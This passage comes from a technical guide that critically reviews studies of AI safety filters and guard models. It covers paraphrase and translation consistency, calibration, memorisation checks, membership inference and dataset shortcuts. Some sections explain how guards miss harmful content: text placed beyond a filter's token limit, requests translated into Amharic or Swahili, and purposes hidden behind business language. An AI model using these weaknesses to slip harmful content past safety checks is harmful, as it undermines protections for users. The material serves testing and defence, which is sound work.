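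Pinneri and Louizos also wrote refusals by hand, so these comparisons don't depend on a language model preserving the meaning. Two of these refusals, described earlier, received safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Averages can hide such differences. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98 across prompts, but after one prompt its score differed from another refusal's by 0.96.

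The rates in the first column probably come from few responses. Llama Guard 3 1B had a label flip rate of 79.49% on responses it scored below 0.5, which is consistent with 31 flips among 39 responses. A rate of 0.06% in the confidently safe group requires at least 1,500 responses. The guards evidently rated most responses as harmless, so the high flip rates apply to a small minority of the test.

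Another weakness is that the same 4-billion-parameter model both wrote and checked the rewordings. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgement on a public set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Of the 301 pairs it accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Precision exceeded 90% only when they kept its most confident decisions and discarded the rest, which lost over 93% of the truly equivalent pairs. Some of their published examples also change the meaning, such as "Don't let anyone in" paired with "Prevent any unauthorized access".

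The 64% probably understates the quality of the rewordings, because only a quarter of the pairs in that public set were equivalent. The judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and 10% of the others. If 80% of the generated rewordings were good, the same acceptance rates would mean that about 96% of the accepted rewordings were good. But one bad rewording is enough to register a flip, and even at 96%, a set of ten accepted rewordings would have about a 36% chance of containing a bad one.

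### Training on paraphrase sets

Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned each guard with LoRA to give similar scores to all rewordings of a response. For a set with safety scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ they computed one target $\hat p$ and minimised

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

This loss uses no safety labels, so a guard could reduce it to zero by giving everything the same score. With the mean as the target, the guards drifted towards "safe". The larger guards no longer scored any responses as confidently unsafe, and accuracy on BeaverTails, which has human labels, fell slightly. The mean is prone to this drift because a few high scores can pull it above 0.5. Since the guards already scored most of the responses as safe, raising every score was probably also an easy way to make the sets agree. The median did little better as a target, and accuracy also fell.

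Their skew-aware target tries to follow the main cluster of scores instead. Suppose a guard gives five rewordings safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.85 and 0.95. The mean is 0.51, so training on it would push all five towards a "safe" verdict, even though the guard called three of them unsafe. The skew-aware method works as follows:

1. Convert the scores to logits. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile here are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.85, with logits of −1.10, −0.85 and 1.73.
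2. Compute Bowley's skewness, $(Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2)/(Q_3 - Q_1)$, which is 0.82. A positive value means that the tail is on the high side.
3. For a high tail, use the 25th percentile as the target, which is 0.25 here. For a low tail, use the 75th percentile, and for a roughly symmetric set, the 40th.

Training now pulls the scores of 0.85 and 0.95 down towards the other three. Pinneri and Louizos call the method conservative, but it favours "safe" when a few scores are much lower than the rest. If the scores were 0.05, 0.15, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, the target would be 0.75. If that response is harmful, the two low scores are the correct ones, and training teaches the guard to pass wordings it used to flag. No rule based only on the guard's own scores can distinguish a mistaken minority of scores from a correct one.

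### What the training changed

The table shows each guard before and after skew-aware training. The first two columns of results split the flips by whether the original text's safety score was below 0.5. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were measured on BeaverTails.

| Guard | Flips, original unsafe | Flips, original safe | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
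| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.3% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

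Pinneri and Louizos report that training reduced variability across rewordings by about 58%. That matches the fall in the unweighted average of the three score groups' flip rates, from 36.1% to 14.9%. This average gives a group of a few dozen items as much weight as one of well over a thousand.

Weighting every response equally could reverse the conclusion. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the flip rates among responses called unsafe are consistent with 31 flips in 39 responses before training and 32 in 87 after it. So the rate may have fallen only because the guard called more responses unsafe, while the number of flips stayed about the same. Flips among the much larger number of "safe" responses more than doubled. If the test had 2,000 responses, the total with a flip would have risen from about 56 to about 87. Three of the other guards show a similar increase under the same assumption. These counts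 are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they aren't proof, but a claim of better consistency should include the flip rate over all responses.

Results on unfamiliar styles were also mixed. Pinneri and Louizos tested the guards on responses rewritten as pirate talk, legalese, Shakespearean English and melodrama, styles not used in training. After training, verdict flips among confidently unsafe responses fell for all six guards. Among confidently safe responses, flips rose for three guards, from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B, from 13.3% to 17.0% for its 1B version and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Flips fell for the other three, most sharply for Granite Guardian 2B, from 49.4% to 30.3%.

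The accuracy gains averaged 1.6 points, and much of that could come from a general shift towards "unsafe" verdicts. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma tend to miss harmful content, so lowering all their safety scores would help on BeaverTails even if they handled rewordings no better. Fitting a constant to the untrained guards' scores, as Platt scaling does, would show how much of the gain comes from that shift.

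### Consistency and calibration

Pinneri and Louizos suggest that consistency and calibration improve each other. There is a good mathematical reason to expect consistency to help the probabilities. All rewordings of an item share the same true label $y$, so if their scores are $s_i$ with mean $\bar s$, the average Brier score of the set is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y)^2 = (\bar s - y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2.$$

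If two wordings of an unsafe request score 0.9 and 0.5, the average squared error is 0.13, of which 0.09 is the squared error of the mean score and 0.04 is the variance between the scores. Giving both wordings the mean score of 0.7 removes the 0.04. A service could get the same benefit without retraining by averaging the scores of several rewordings, though this takes more compute. However, squared error measures total loss, so the reduction may come from better refinement rather than better calibration.

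The measured gains in calibration probably came from consistency training making the scores less extreme, which helps an overconfident guard but harms a well-calibrated one. The temperature that best corrected Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 5.0 before training to 3.2 after it, so the trained guard needed less softening. For Granite Guardian 8B it fell from 0.96 to 0.57. A temperature below 1 sharpens scores, so training had left that guard underconfident. Its ECE rose from 0.087 to 0.127, and ECE also rose for the smaller Granite guard. Pinneri and Louizos report that ECE fell by up to 40%, but the largest drop in their tables is 35%.

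The evidence that calibration improves consistency is weaker. Temperature scaling changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't change the label flip rate over all items. Pinneri and Louizos prove this and confirm it. The flip rate within each score group did change. For ShieldGemma 9B, the rate in the middle group dropped from 50% to 3.2% because scaling moved many stable responses into that group. The average over the three groups fell from 29.8% to 1.1% even though no verdict changed, which is another reason not to use that average to measure consistency.

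A filter can be calibrated or consistent without being both, so a service has to test for each. Suppose a filter gives every rewording of an item the same score, either 0.99 or 0.01, and is correct on 80% of the items at each score. It is consistent but has an ECE of 0.19. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 3.3 would lower its confidence to 0.80 and remove the calibration error without changing its consistency. The tone-based filter described earlier is calibrated on its own dataset but inconsistent.

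### The same request in another language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards on 1,220 labelled actions by AI agents. They translated only the user's request, leaving the agent's history, the proposed action and the correct label unchanged. For guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the table gives the average share of verdicts that changed, in percentage points above each guard's placebo rate.

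| Language | Five general-purpose models | Four models trained as agent guards |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| German | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Turkish | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Swahili | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Amharic | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Flips were generally more common in languages with less text available for training. English rewordings had a smaller effect, at most 1.4 points above the placebo for the general-purpose models. These rates count individual rewordings, so they can't be compared with the label flip rates of Pinneri and Louizos.

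The kind of error tended to depend on model size. On Amharic requests, the share of attacks caught by Nemotron Nano 9B fell by 7.4 points, while the false-alarm rate of the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 rose by 5.0 points. Testing only in English would miss both problems.

Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts in any language, but its verdicts also matched the originals in all 3,660 comparisons when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. The agent's history contained enough information to reach the verdicts on this benchmark, so the result doesn't show how consistent Gemini would be when the verdict depends on the request.

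A few requests accounted for much of the inconsistency. TS-Guard, one of the specialised guards, blocked 12% of the actions that followed one hotel request in English and 92% when the request was in Turkish. The 1,220 actions come from only 58 requests, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their error ranges are probably too narrow. Resampling whole requests, along with everything derived from them, would give more accurate ranges. Nobody on the team read Swahili or Amharic, so some changed verdicts in those languages may reflect translation errors.

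### The filter's own instructions

A filter that reads a written policy can also change its verdict when someone rewords the policy. Weng and colleagues tested this with general-purpose models judging whether AI agents had broken a safety policy. They changed the policy's syntax or vocabulary, or moved its exceptions to the beginning. Three annotators had to agree that each new version kept the original's scope, exceptions, burden of proof and other features. As a control, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

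| Model | Identical reruns | Equivalent policies, above reruns | Moved exceptions, above reruns | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The lenient policy changed several times as many verdicts as the cosmetic changes did, and nearly all of those went from "unsafe" to "safe" as intended. These results don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the models react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The cosmetic effect is still large enough to matter. It persisted on clear-cut cases for all four smaller models, so the ambiguous cases that Weng and colleagues deliberately included as half of their main sample can't fully explain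 it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one larger model, showed no effect beyond noise.

The control is necessary because a filter that ignores its policy will pass any test that only rewords the policy without changing its meaning. *LPG* (2026) uses a more targeted version, which deletes only the rule that an unsafe item breaks, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. It apparently relied more on what it had learned about harm than on the rules it received, so relaxing a rule might do little to change what such a guard blocks.

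Developers who write their own instructions should rerun the paraphrase test with several equivalent versions of those instructions, and refit the calibration for the one they choose. They should also vary the order of the answer options, because Hu saw large shifts after swapping two letters.

### Length and position

Many filters read only the first part of a long text, so a harmful passage near the end may have no effect on the score. The classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained to generate a verdict read 128 tokens of each prompt, and those with a separate classification layer read 256. In WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreaks, 81% of the harmful adversarial prompts were longer than 128 tokens and 19% were longer than 256. Neither recalibration nor a paraphrase test on short prompts can reveal this problem.

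A direct test is to place the same harmful passage at the start, middle and end of harmless documents of, say, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, then score all nine versions. If the score falls only when the passage comes late, truncation is the likely cause. If it falls with length regardless of the passage's position, the filter may be diluting the evidence by averaging over the whole text, as the linear probes described earlier do. The tester should also score the harmless documents alone as a baseline, and check that the surrounding text doesn't change the passage's meaning, for example by turning a threat into a quotation in a news report.

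None of the studies above isolates the effect of position on an ordinary prompt filter. The closest evidence is from Weng and colleagues, who edited policies without changing their meaning. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive of these edits for three of the five models they tested.

### Random seeds

Retraining a filter with a different random seed can change its verdicts even if the data and settings stay the same. Alderete and colleagues found a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points in false-alarm rates on harmless but alarming prompts. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, two runs will differ by 15 to 20 points on average. The two filters must then disagree on at least that share of the prompts, and on more if some verdicts change in each direction.

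After an update, a classifier may block a request that it passed last week, which users see as inconsistency. A developer can measure this by training three or more copies and counting how often each pair disagrees on the same items. The copies need thresholds that give equal false-alarm rates, or differences in strictness will look like disagreement about content. Lowering the learning rate may help. When Alderete and colleagues cut it to a quarter for their LoRA encoder, the standard deviation of its accuracy on familiar prompts fell from 2.0 to 0.65 points. They didn't report whether its verdicts on unfamiliar prompts also became steadier.

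## Checking whether training examples have been memorised

A filter can label a training example correctly because it has learned what makes such content harmful, or only because it has memorised the example. A training accuracy of 99% doesn't show which is the case, and memorising examples doesn't help the filter label new prompts. Memorised examples also distort calibration if they are in the data a developer uses to correct the filter's scores.

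### Comparing filters trained with and without an example

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation by asking how much an example's presence in training changes the filter's verdict on it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}).$$

The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a developer trains 100 filters with a certain jailbreak prompt and 100 without it. If 98 of the first group and 35 of the second label the prompt correctly, its memorisation value is 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63. If 99 filters trained with a blunt threat and 98 trained without it label the threat correctly, its value is 0.01. Both examples were used in training equally often, but filters almost always label the threat correctly without training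 on it.

Averaged over a training set, the first probability is the filter's training accuracy and the second is its accuracy on items left out of training. Average memorisation is the difference between them, so accuracies of 99% and 87% give an average of 0.12.

Memorisation can be useful. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised images included both unusual and mislabelled examples, and accuracy on each of 1,298 test images depended heavily on a single training image. A filter may likewise catch a rare type of jailbreak only because it memorised the one example in its training data. A developer therefore needs to know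 how much of a filter's accuracy comes from memorisation, but shouldn't necessarily try to eliminate it.

Measuring the values directly would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples, because each example needs its own set of runs without it. Feldman and Zhang reduced the number by making every run count for every example:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
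2. Repeat this with thousands of different random subsets.
3. For each example, compare how often the models that trained on it were right with how often the others were.

Feldman and Zhang used 2,000 training runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller image datasets. That is far too many for most guard models. If one fine-tuning run takes five hours, 2,000 runs take more than a year on one machine. With only 20 runs, about 14 include any given example and 6 don't, so the standard error of its memorisation value can reach 0.24. That is too imprecise for single examples, but averages over large groups are more precise, so a developer could use 20 runs to check whether a filter memorises jailbreaks more than hate speech.

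Retraining only the last layer takes much less compute than retraining the whole model, but Feldman and Zhang found that it failed completely to detect memorised examples. Most of the memorisation happened in the deeper layers, which had already trained on the full dataset. Freezing a finished guard model and refitting its output layer on subsets would probably fail for the same reason.

### Searching for duplicates

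A check that takes far fewer resources is to search the training data for copies of test items. An exact search ignores differences in capitals, spaces and punctuation and looks for identical texts. It catches obvious leaks, such as the Aegis 2.0 test prompts that also appear in that dataset's training set.

A near-duplicate search can split each text into overlapping five-word sequences and measure similarity as the number of sequences two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. If two 20-word prompts differ by one word near the middle, they share 11 of 21 sequences, for a similarity of 0.52. If every fifth word differs, the similarity is zero. The cutoff therefore has to be fairly low, perhaps 0.3, and someone should read a sample of the matches. Prompts that share a long jailbreak template but ask for different things will also match, so it helps to compare the template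 and the request separately.

A search for shared words misses examples that have been reworded or translated. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose for all four, including from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral and from 55.3% to 58.1% for Qwen. The comparison models weren't trained on any Arabic questions, so part of the gain may come from extra training on exam questions. Even so, a developer who trains a filter on a translation of a public English dataset shouldn't test it on the original.

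Comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, can find some reworded and translated copies. It also matches harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic, so its matches need more checking.

Even a thorough search covers only the data the developer has. The original training data of the language model a filter is built on may include a public benchmark, and few companies publish that data. A match also doesn't prove memorisation, because the filter might have labelled the item correctly without being trained on it. Reporting accuracy separately for test items with and without matches gives some idea of how much the duplicates affect the results.

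### The gap between training items and fresh items

Searching for duplicates can identify examples that a classifier could have memorised. To measure the average effect of memorisation, the developer can compare the classifier's accuracy on training items and fresh items. The fresh items should come from the same sources as the training items. Before training, the developer should group near-copies and then set the fresh items aside at random. Under these conditions, the difference in accuracy is an estimate of average memorisation as defined above.

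Log loss and confidence provide information that accuracy does not. Suppose a filter has a confidence of 0.98 on every item and is right about 99% of the training items and 87% of the fresh ones. Its log loss is 0.06 on the training items and 0.53 on the fresh ones. It is underconfident by 1 point on the training items and overconfident by 11 points on the fresh ones. The gap in log loss can keep growing after both accuracies have levelled off, so it is worth recording at every checkpoint.

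The gap in accuracy between training items and fresh items is misleading if the two sets also differ in some other way. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard 3 8B's from 51.1% to 24.8%. The paper interprets Qwen3Guard's drop as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly because the guard had trained on them.

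But the mix of prompts explains Llama Guard's entire drop in accuracy. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones, so the new set had proportionally fewer harmless prompts for it to pass. The published accuracies imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones.

Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the new ones. However, the new prompts hid their purpose behind business or research language, which makes them harder to catch whether or not the guard had memorised anything. Some labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a new prompt that guards miss is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would call harmless.

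### Rewording the training items

A rewording test compares a filter's accuracy on each training item with its accuracy on a reworded version, so it doesn't require two sets of items matched for difficulty. If the filter has memorised the wording of its training items, rewording them should lower its accuracy. Some filters make more mistakes on any reworded text, so the same test is needed on items the filter wasn't trained on, as a control.

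Here is an invented result:

| Items | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 99% | 86% | 13 points |
| Fresh | 87% | 85% | 2 points |

Rewording lowered the filter's accuracy by 13 points on training items and by 2 points on fresh ones. The 2-point drop measures the filter's general sensitivity to rewording, so the other 11 points lost on training items suggest memorisation. Before rewording, the filter scored 12 points higher on training items than on fresh ones, and afterwards it scored only 1 point higher. Its accuracy on new prompts is therefore probably about 85% to 87%, despite the 99% on its training data.

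The subtraction slightly overstates memorisation because rewording sometimes corrects a wrong verdict, and the fresh items have more wrong verdicts to correct. If verdicts flip at random, the fragility that lowers accuracy by 2 points on fresh items would lower it by about 2.6 on training items, so the split is closer to 10 points for memorisation and 3 for fragility. Sample size matters more. With 1,000 items in each group, the standard error of the 11-point difference would be between 1 and 2 points, but with 100 it would be 4 or 5.

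Both groups need the same rewording method and the same check that the meaning hasn't changed. The reported result should be accuracy over individual rewordings, not the label flip rate.

This check can miss memorisation if the filter trained on several wordings of each item. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this from the Hubble language models, which they built to study memorisation. They inserted each chosen text into the training data a randomly selected number of times, from 0 to 256. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Because these models generate text rather than classify it, the results apply to filters only by analogy.

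In one variant, Wei and colleagues inserted reworded versions of invented biographies instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the personal details when asked in a new way. With many copies, the larger model trained on reworded biographies answered questions that gave only a person's name better than the one trained on exact copies. But when they inserted reworded MMLU questions, the model failed to answer the originals, so varied wording doesn't always produce a lasting memory.

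A developer who adds rewordings to the training data should therefore keep one style of rewording out of training for this check. A style that differs too much from the training text may lower accuracy on all items, which would show up as a drop on the fresh ones.

### Small edits that make a harmful item harmless

A reworded item keeps its label, so a filter that reacts to a few alarming words can still pass the rewording check. A stricter test changes a few words in a harmful training item to make it harmless, so that the correct label changes from "unsafe" to "safe". For example, "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" might become "How do I get into my own flat without a key?" A filter that has memorised the original as "unsafe" will tend to flag both versions.

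This test also needs fresh pairs as a control. Suppose the filter flags 30% of the harmless versions made from training items and 18% of those made from fresh items. The 18% rate suggests that the filter often reacts to topics or words instead of intent, and the 12-point difference suggests memorisation. The filter must also reliably flag the unedited versions, because a filter that flags nothing would score perfectly on the harmless ones.

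Wei and colleagues found this pattern in the Hubble models with WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test in which a small change to the sentence can reverse the answer. Models trained on WinoGrande items did worse on slightly changed versions of those items than on items they had never seen. They also did worse when the same items appeared in a new question format. The memorised answer seems to have interfered with reading the changed sentence.

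Good edits take time to write, and people may disagree about whether the result is harmless. The JBB-Behaviors dataset from *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a useful model. It matches each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for examples of businesses that misused charitable donations. These pairs differ by more than a word or two, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the harmless requests are borderline.

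*InjecGuard* (2024) describes a method that is easier to automate. It finds the words whose frequency rank differs most between harmful and harmless data, has a language model write harmless sentences around them, and uses language models to check the results. This tests whether a filter overreacts to certain words in general, but not whether it memorised a particular training example, because the sentences are new.

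### Membership inference

The checks above need a list of training items, which outside evaluators rarely have. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to predict whether an item was in its training data. The simplest version computes the model's loss on the item and labels it as training data if the loss is low.

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the test ranks a random training item above a random unused one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the AUC of the loss test on the largest Hubble model, which trained on 500 billion tokens:

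| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best of the four methods that Wei and colleagues tried reached only 0.58 for texts that appeared once. A failed membership test is therefore weak evidence that an item wasn't in training. These figures are more trustworthy than most because the texts were inserted at random, so the used and unused texts don't differ in any other systematic way.

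Items in a filter's fine-tuning set may be easier to detect. A 200-token text copied 256 times makes up about a ten-millionth of 500 billion tokens, while one item in a fine-tuning set of 40,000 makes up a far larger share of its set and may pass through training several times. Wei and colleagues also found that models memorised a text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger training set. Memory of texts inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while memory of texts inserted in the last quarter was stronger than usual. Fine-tuning comes last, so memory of its items has less time to fade. However, a filter learns just one label per item, which gives a membership test much less evidence than a whole passage would.

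Membership tests can also give misleading results when the training examples differ from the unused ones in some other way. One benchmark used older Wikipedia articles as training items and newer ones as unused items, and later researchers found that clues about dates were enough to separate them. A test that compares a filter's 2023 training prompts with prompts collected in 2026 would have the same problem.

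Translation can also hide training items from these checks. Abbas and colleagues trained models on Arabic versions of MMLU questions, then tested for memorisation of the English versions using Min-K%++, a method based on the least probable tokens in a text. Its AUC was between 0.33 and 0.44 for every model, so it did not detect the exposure that had accompanied higher scores.

If the model under test generates text, an evaluator can also give it the beginning of an item and check whether it reproduces the rest. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-4.1, which it used as a filter on the AgentDojo benchmark. The model's continuations closely matched the original text for 3.5% of the items, and the paper concluded that GPT-4.1 probably hadn't memorised the benchmark. The method suits general-purpose models used as filters and the base models of guards, but a guard that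 answers only "safe" or "unsafe" could have memorised the labels without being able to continue the prompts.

### Planting examples with arbitrary labels

A developer who controls the training run can avoid most of these ambiguities by adding examples with random labels, such as a few hundred unusual but harmless sentences, each labelled by coin flip. A filter that hasn't seen these sentences will match their labels half the time on average, so any accuracy above 50% is memorisation. This gives Feldman and Zhang's measure from a single run, because the probability of a correct label without the example is 0.5 by design.

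Suppose a developer adds 400 such sentences to 80,000 training items. The filter gives 52% of them their assigned label after one epoch, 58% after two and 75% after three. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so 52% is consistent with no memorisation. The other two figures correspond to average memorisation values of 0.08 and 0.25. If accuracy on fresh items stopped improving after the second epoch, the third epoch mostly added memorisation. Planting some sentences several times would show how quickly memorisation grows with duplicates.

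Planted sentences with arbitrary labels show how readily a training run memorises, but not how much of the real data it has memorised. A filter has to memorise an arbitrary label to get it right, while it can often learn a real label from similar items. Unusual sentences may also be easier to memorise than ordinary prompts because they resemble nothing else in the training set. The planted sentences should differ from one another, or the filter may apply one sentence's label to another.

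The planted sentences should be harmless, because a harmful one labelled "safe" would train the filter to let that content through. Harmless sentences labelled "unsafe" can still cause a few false alarms. It is cleanest to use the planted sentences to choose the training settings, then train the final filter without them.

### Did ProtectAI v2 memorise its test?

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, June 2026) makes the clearest published claim of memorisation in a safety filter. The paper's filter, also called GuardNet, uses three small neural networks to screen for prompt injections and jailbreaks. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task.

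Neves and colleagues compared GuardNet with ProtectAI v2, a widely used filter with 184 million parameters. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a test of 50 prompts that were written by a language model and overlapped with public data, but an F1 of 0.000 on the 200 requests in JBB-Behaviors. They took this as evidence of memorisation and as a complete failure to generalise to attacks published after the filter's release.

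A simpler explanation is that JBB-Behaviors doesn't test what ProtectAI v2 was built to do. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the model as a prompt injection detector and states that it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". The harmful items in JBB-Behaviors are plain requests, such as the one about the fake charity. They contain no injected instructions or jailbreaks, so even a perfect injection detector would flag none of them and have an F1 of zero.

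Other details of the comparison weaken the case for memorisation. About 45% of the harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors come from earlier public datasets, so many weren't new. The F1 of 0.000 is supposed to be the best over a range of thresholds, but flagging all 200 requests would give 0.667, so the range must have left out low thresholds. ProtectAI v2 also ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.600. The perfect result on the other test is imprecise, because a filter that gets 6% of prompts wrong has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 50 prompts.

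Results on actual prompt injections suggest that the filter learned a rule that works only moderately well on new data. Protect AI reports 99.93% accuracy on its own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets the filter wasn't trained on. Nearly all the errors on the new datasets were false alarms. Shi and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, without stating which version, on AgentDojo's injections against AI agents. The detector missed 22% of the injections and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean texts. These results are much worse than Protect AI's, but a filter that had only memorised its training data wouldn't catch 78% of injections in an unfamiliar setting.

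ProtectAI v2 flagged every jailbreak in the 50-prompt test, despite the warning on its model card. Its training data included a public jailbreak dataset, so it may have memorised some familiar jailbreaks or learned what they typically look like. Testing it on reworded versions of those jailbreaks and on newly written ones of the same type would help to distinguish these explanations, but testing it on plain harmful requests would not.

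### How leaked items hide overconfidence

Memorised items in the calibration set make the fitted temperature too low, as do the near-copies in a validation set described earlier.

The filter above has a confidence of 0.98 on every item, and it correctly classifies 99% of its training items and 87% of new ones. The table shows the effect of temperature scaling on this filter when part of the calibration set comes from its training data.

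| Leaked share of calibration set | Accuracy on the set | Fitted temperature | Confidence after scaling | Overconfidence on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0% | 2.05 | 0.870 | 0 |
| 20% | 89.4% | 1.83 | 0.894 | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 91.8% | 1.61 | 0.918 | 4.8 points |
| 100% | 99.0% | 0.85 | 0.990 | 12.0 points |

With no leakage, temperature scaling lowers the confidence to match the true accuracy. With 40% leakage, the filter remains overconfident by 4.8 points, even though its expected calibration error on the calibration set is zero. If all the items are leaked, the fitted temperature falls below 1 and makes the overconfidence worse. An audit on data with the same leak would not detect this overconfidence.

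Training examples that leak into the calibration set also distort thresholds. Suppose a developer sets a threshold to flag 1% of the safe calibration items, but 40% of those safe items come from the training data and the filter has learned to give them very low scores. All the flagged items then come from the other 60%, so the false-alarm rate on new safe content is about 1.7%. A conformal threshold has the same problem because leaked items and new ones aren't exchangeable.

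GuardNet's development shows how much a threshold can depend on the data used to choose it. On the 50-prompt test, which Neves and colleagues acknowledge was partly leaked, GuardNet's F1 rose from 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 to a best of 0.92 at 0.65. On JBB-Behaviors, its best F1 was 0.714 at a threshold of 0.80, only slightly above the score from flagging every prompt. The two tests contain different kinds of prompts, so leakage can't explain the whole difference. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set.

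A developer can look for leakage by running the duplicate search on the calibration set and by comparing the classifier's log loss on that set with its loss on training items and on fresh items. If the calibration loss is much closer to the training loss than to the fresh loss, some items have probably leaked. The developer can also fit a second temperature on a few hundred newly labelled messages from the service. If this temperature is clearly higher than the first, the original correction is too weak for real traffic, either because of leakage or because the traffic differs from the calibration data.

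Public benchmarks are a risky source of calibration items for a downloaded guard because its developers may have trained on them. Messages the service collected after the guard's release are safer, as long as someone removes copies of older public prompts, which users often paste in.

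## Testing on datasets left out of training

A filter can do well on new items from its training sources by learning to recognise the sources, even if it has memorised no examples. Suppose a developer takes 5,000 unsafe prompts from a jailbreak collection and 5,000 safe ones from an archive of office email, removes all duplicates and sets aside a random 20% for testing. Every email starts with "Subject:" and no jailbreak does, so a filter that checks only for that word labels the whole test set correctly. On real traffic, it would flag every ordinary question and pass any attack formatted as an email.

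The word "Subject:" is a dataset shortcut here, a feature that reveals which dataset an item came from and therefore its label. The checks for memorisation don't detect it, because a duplicate search finds nothing and removing any one email from the training data would change nothing. Only test items from a dataset that the filter has never trained on can expose the shortcut.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

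1. List the datasets, and merge any that share an origin or a template.
2. Set one dataset aside completely, so that none of it is used for training, validation or calibration.
3. Train the filter on the others, and choose its checkpoint, recalibration and threshold using only those.
4. Score the dataset left out, and record the results for it alone.
5. Repeat for each dataset in turn.
6. Compare each result with an ordinary test on the same dataset, in which the filter has trained on other items from it.

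The gap in step 6 shows how much the ordinary result depended on training and testing with data from the same source. The test evaluates a training method and a collection of data rather than a finished filter, because developers will normally train the deployed filter on all the datasets.

### Fomin's results

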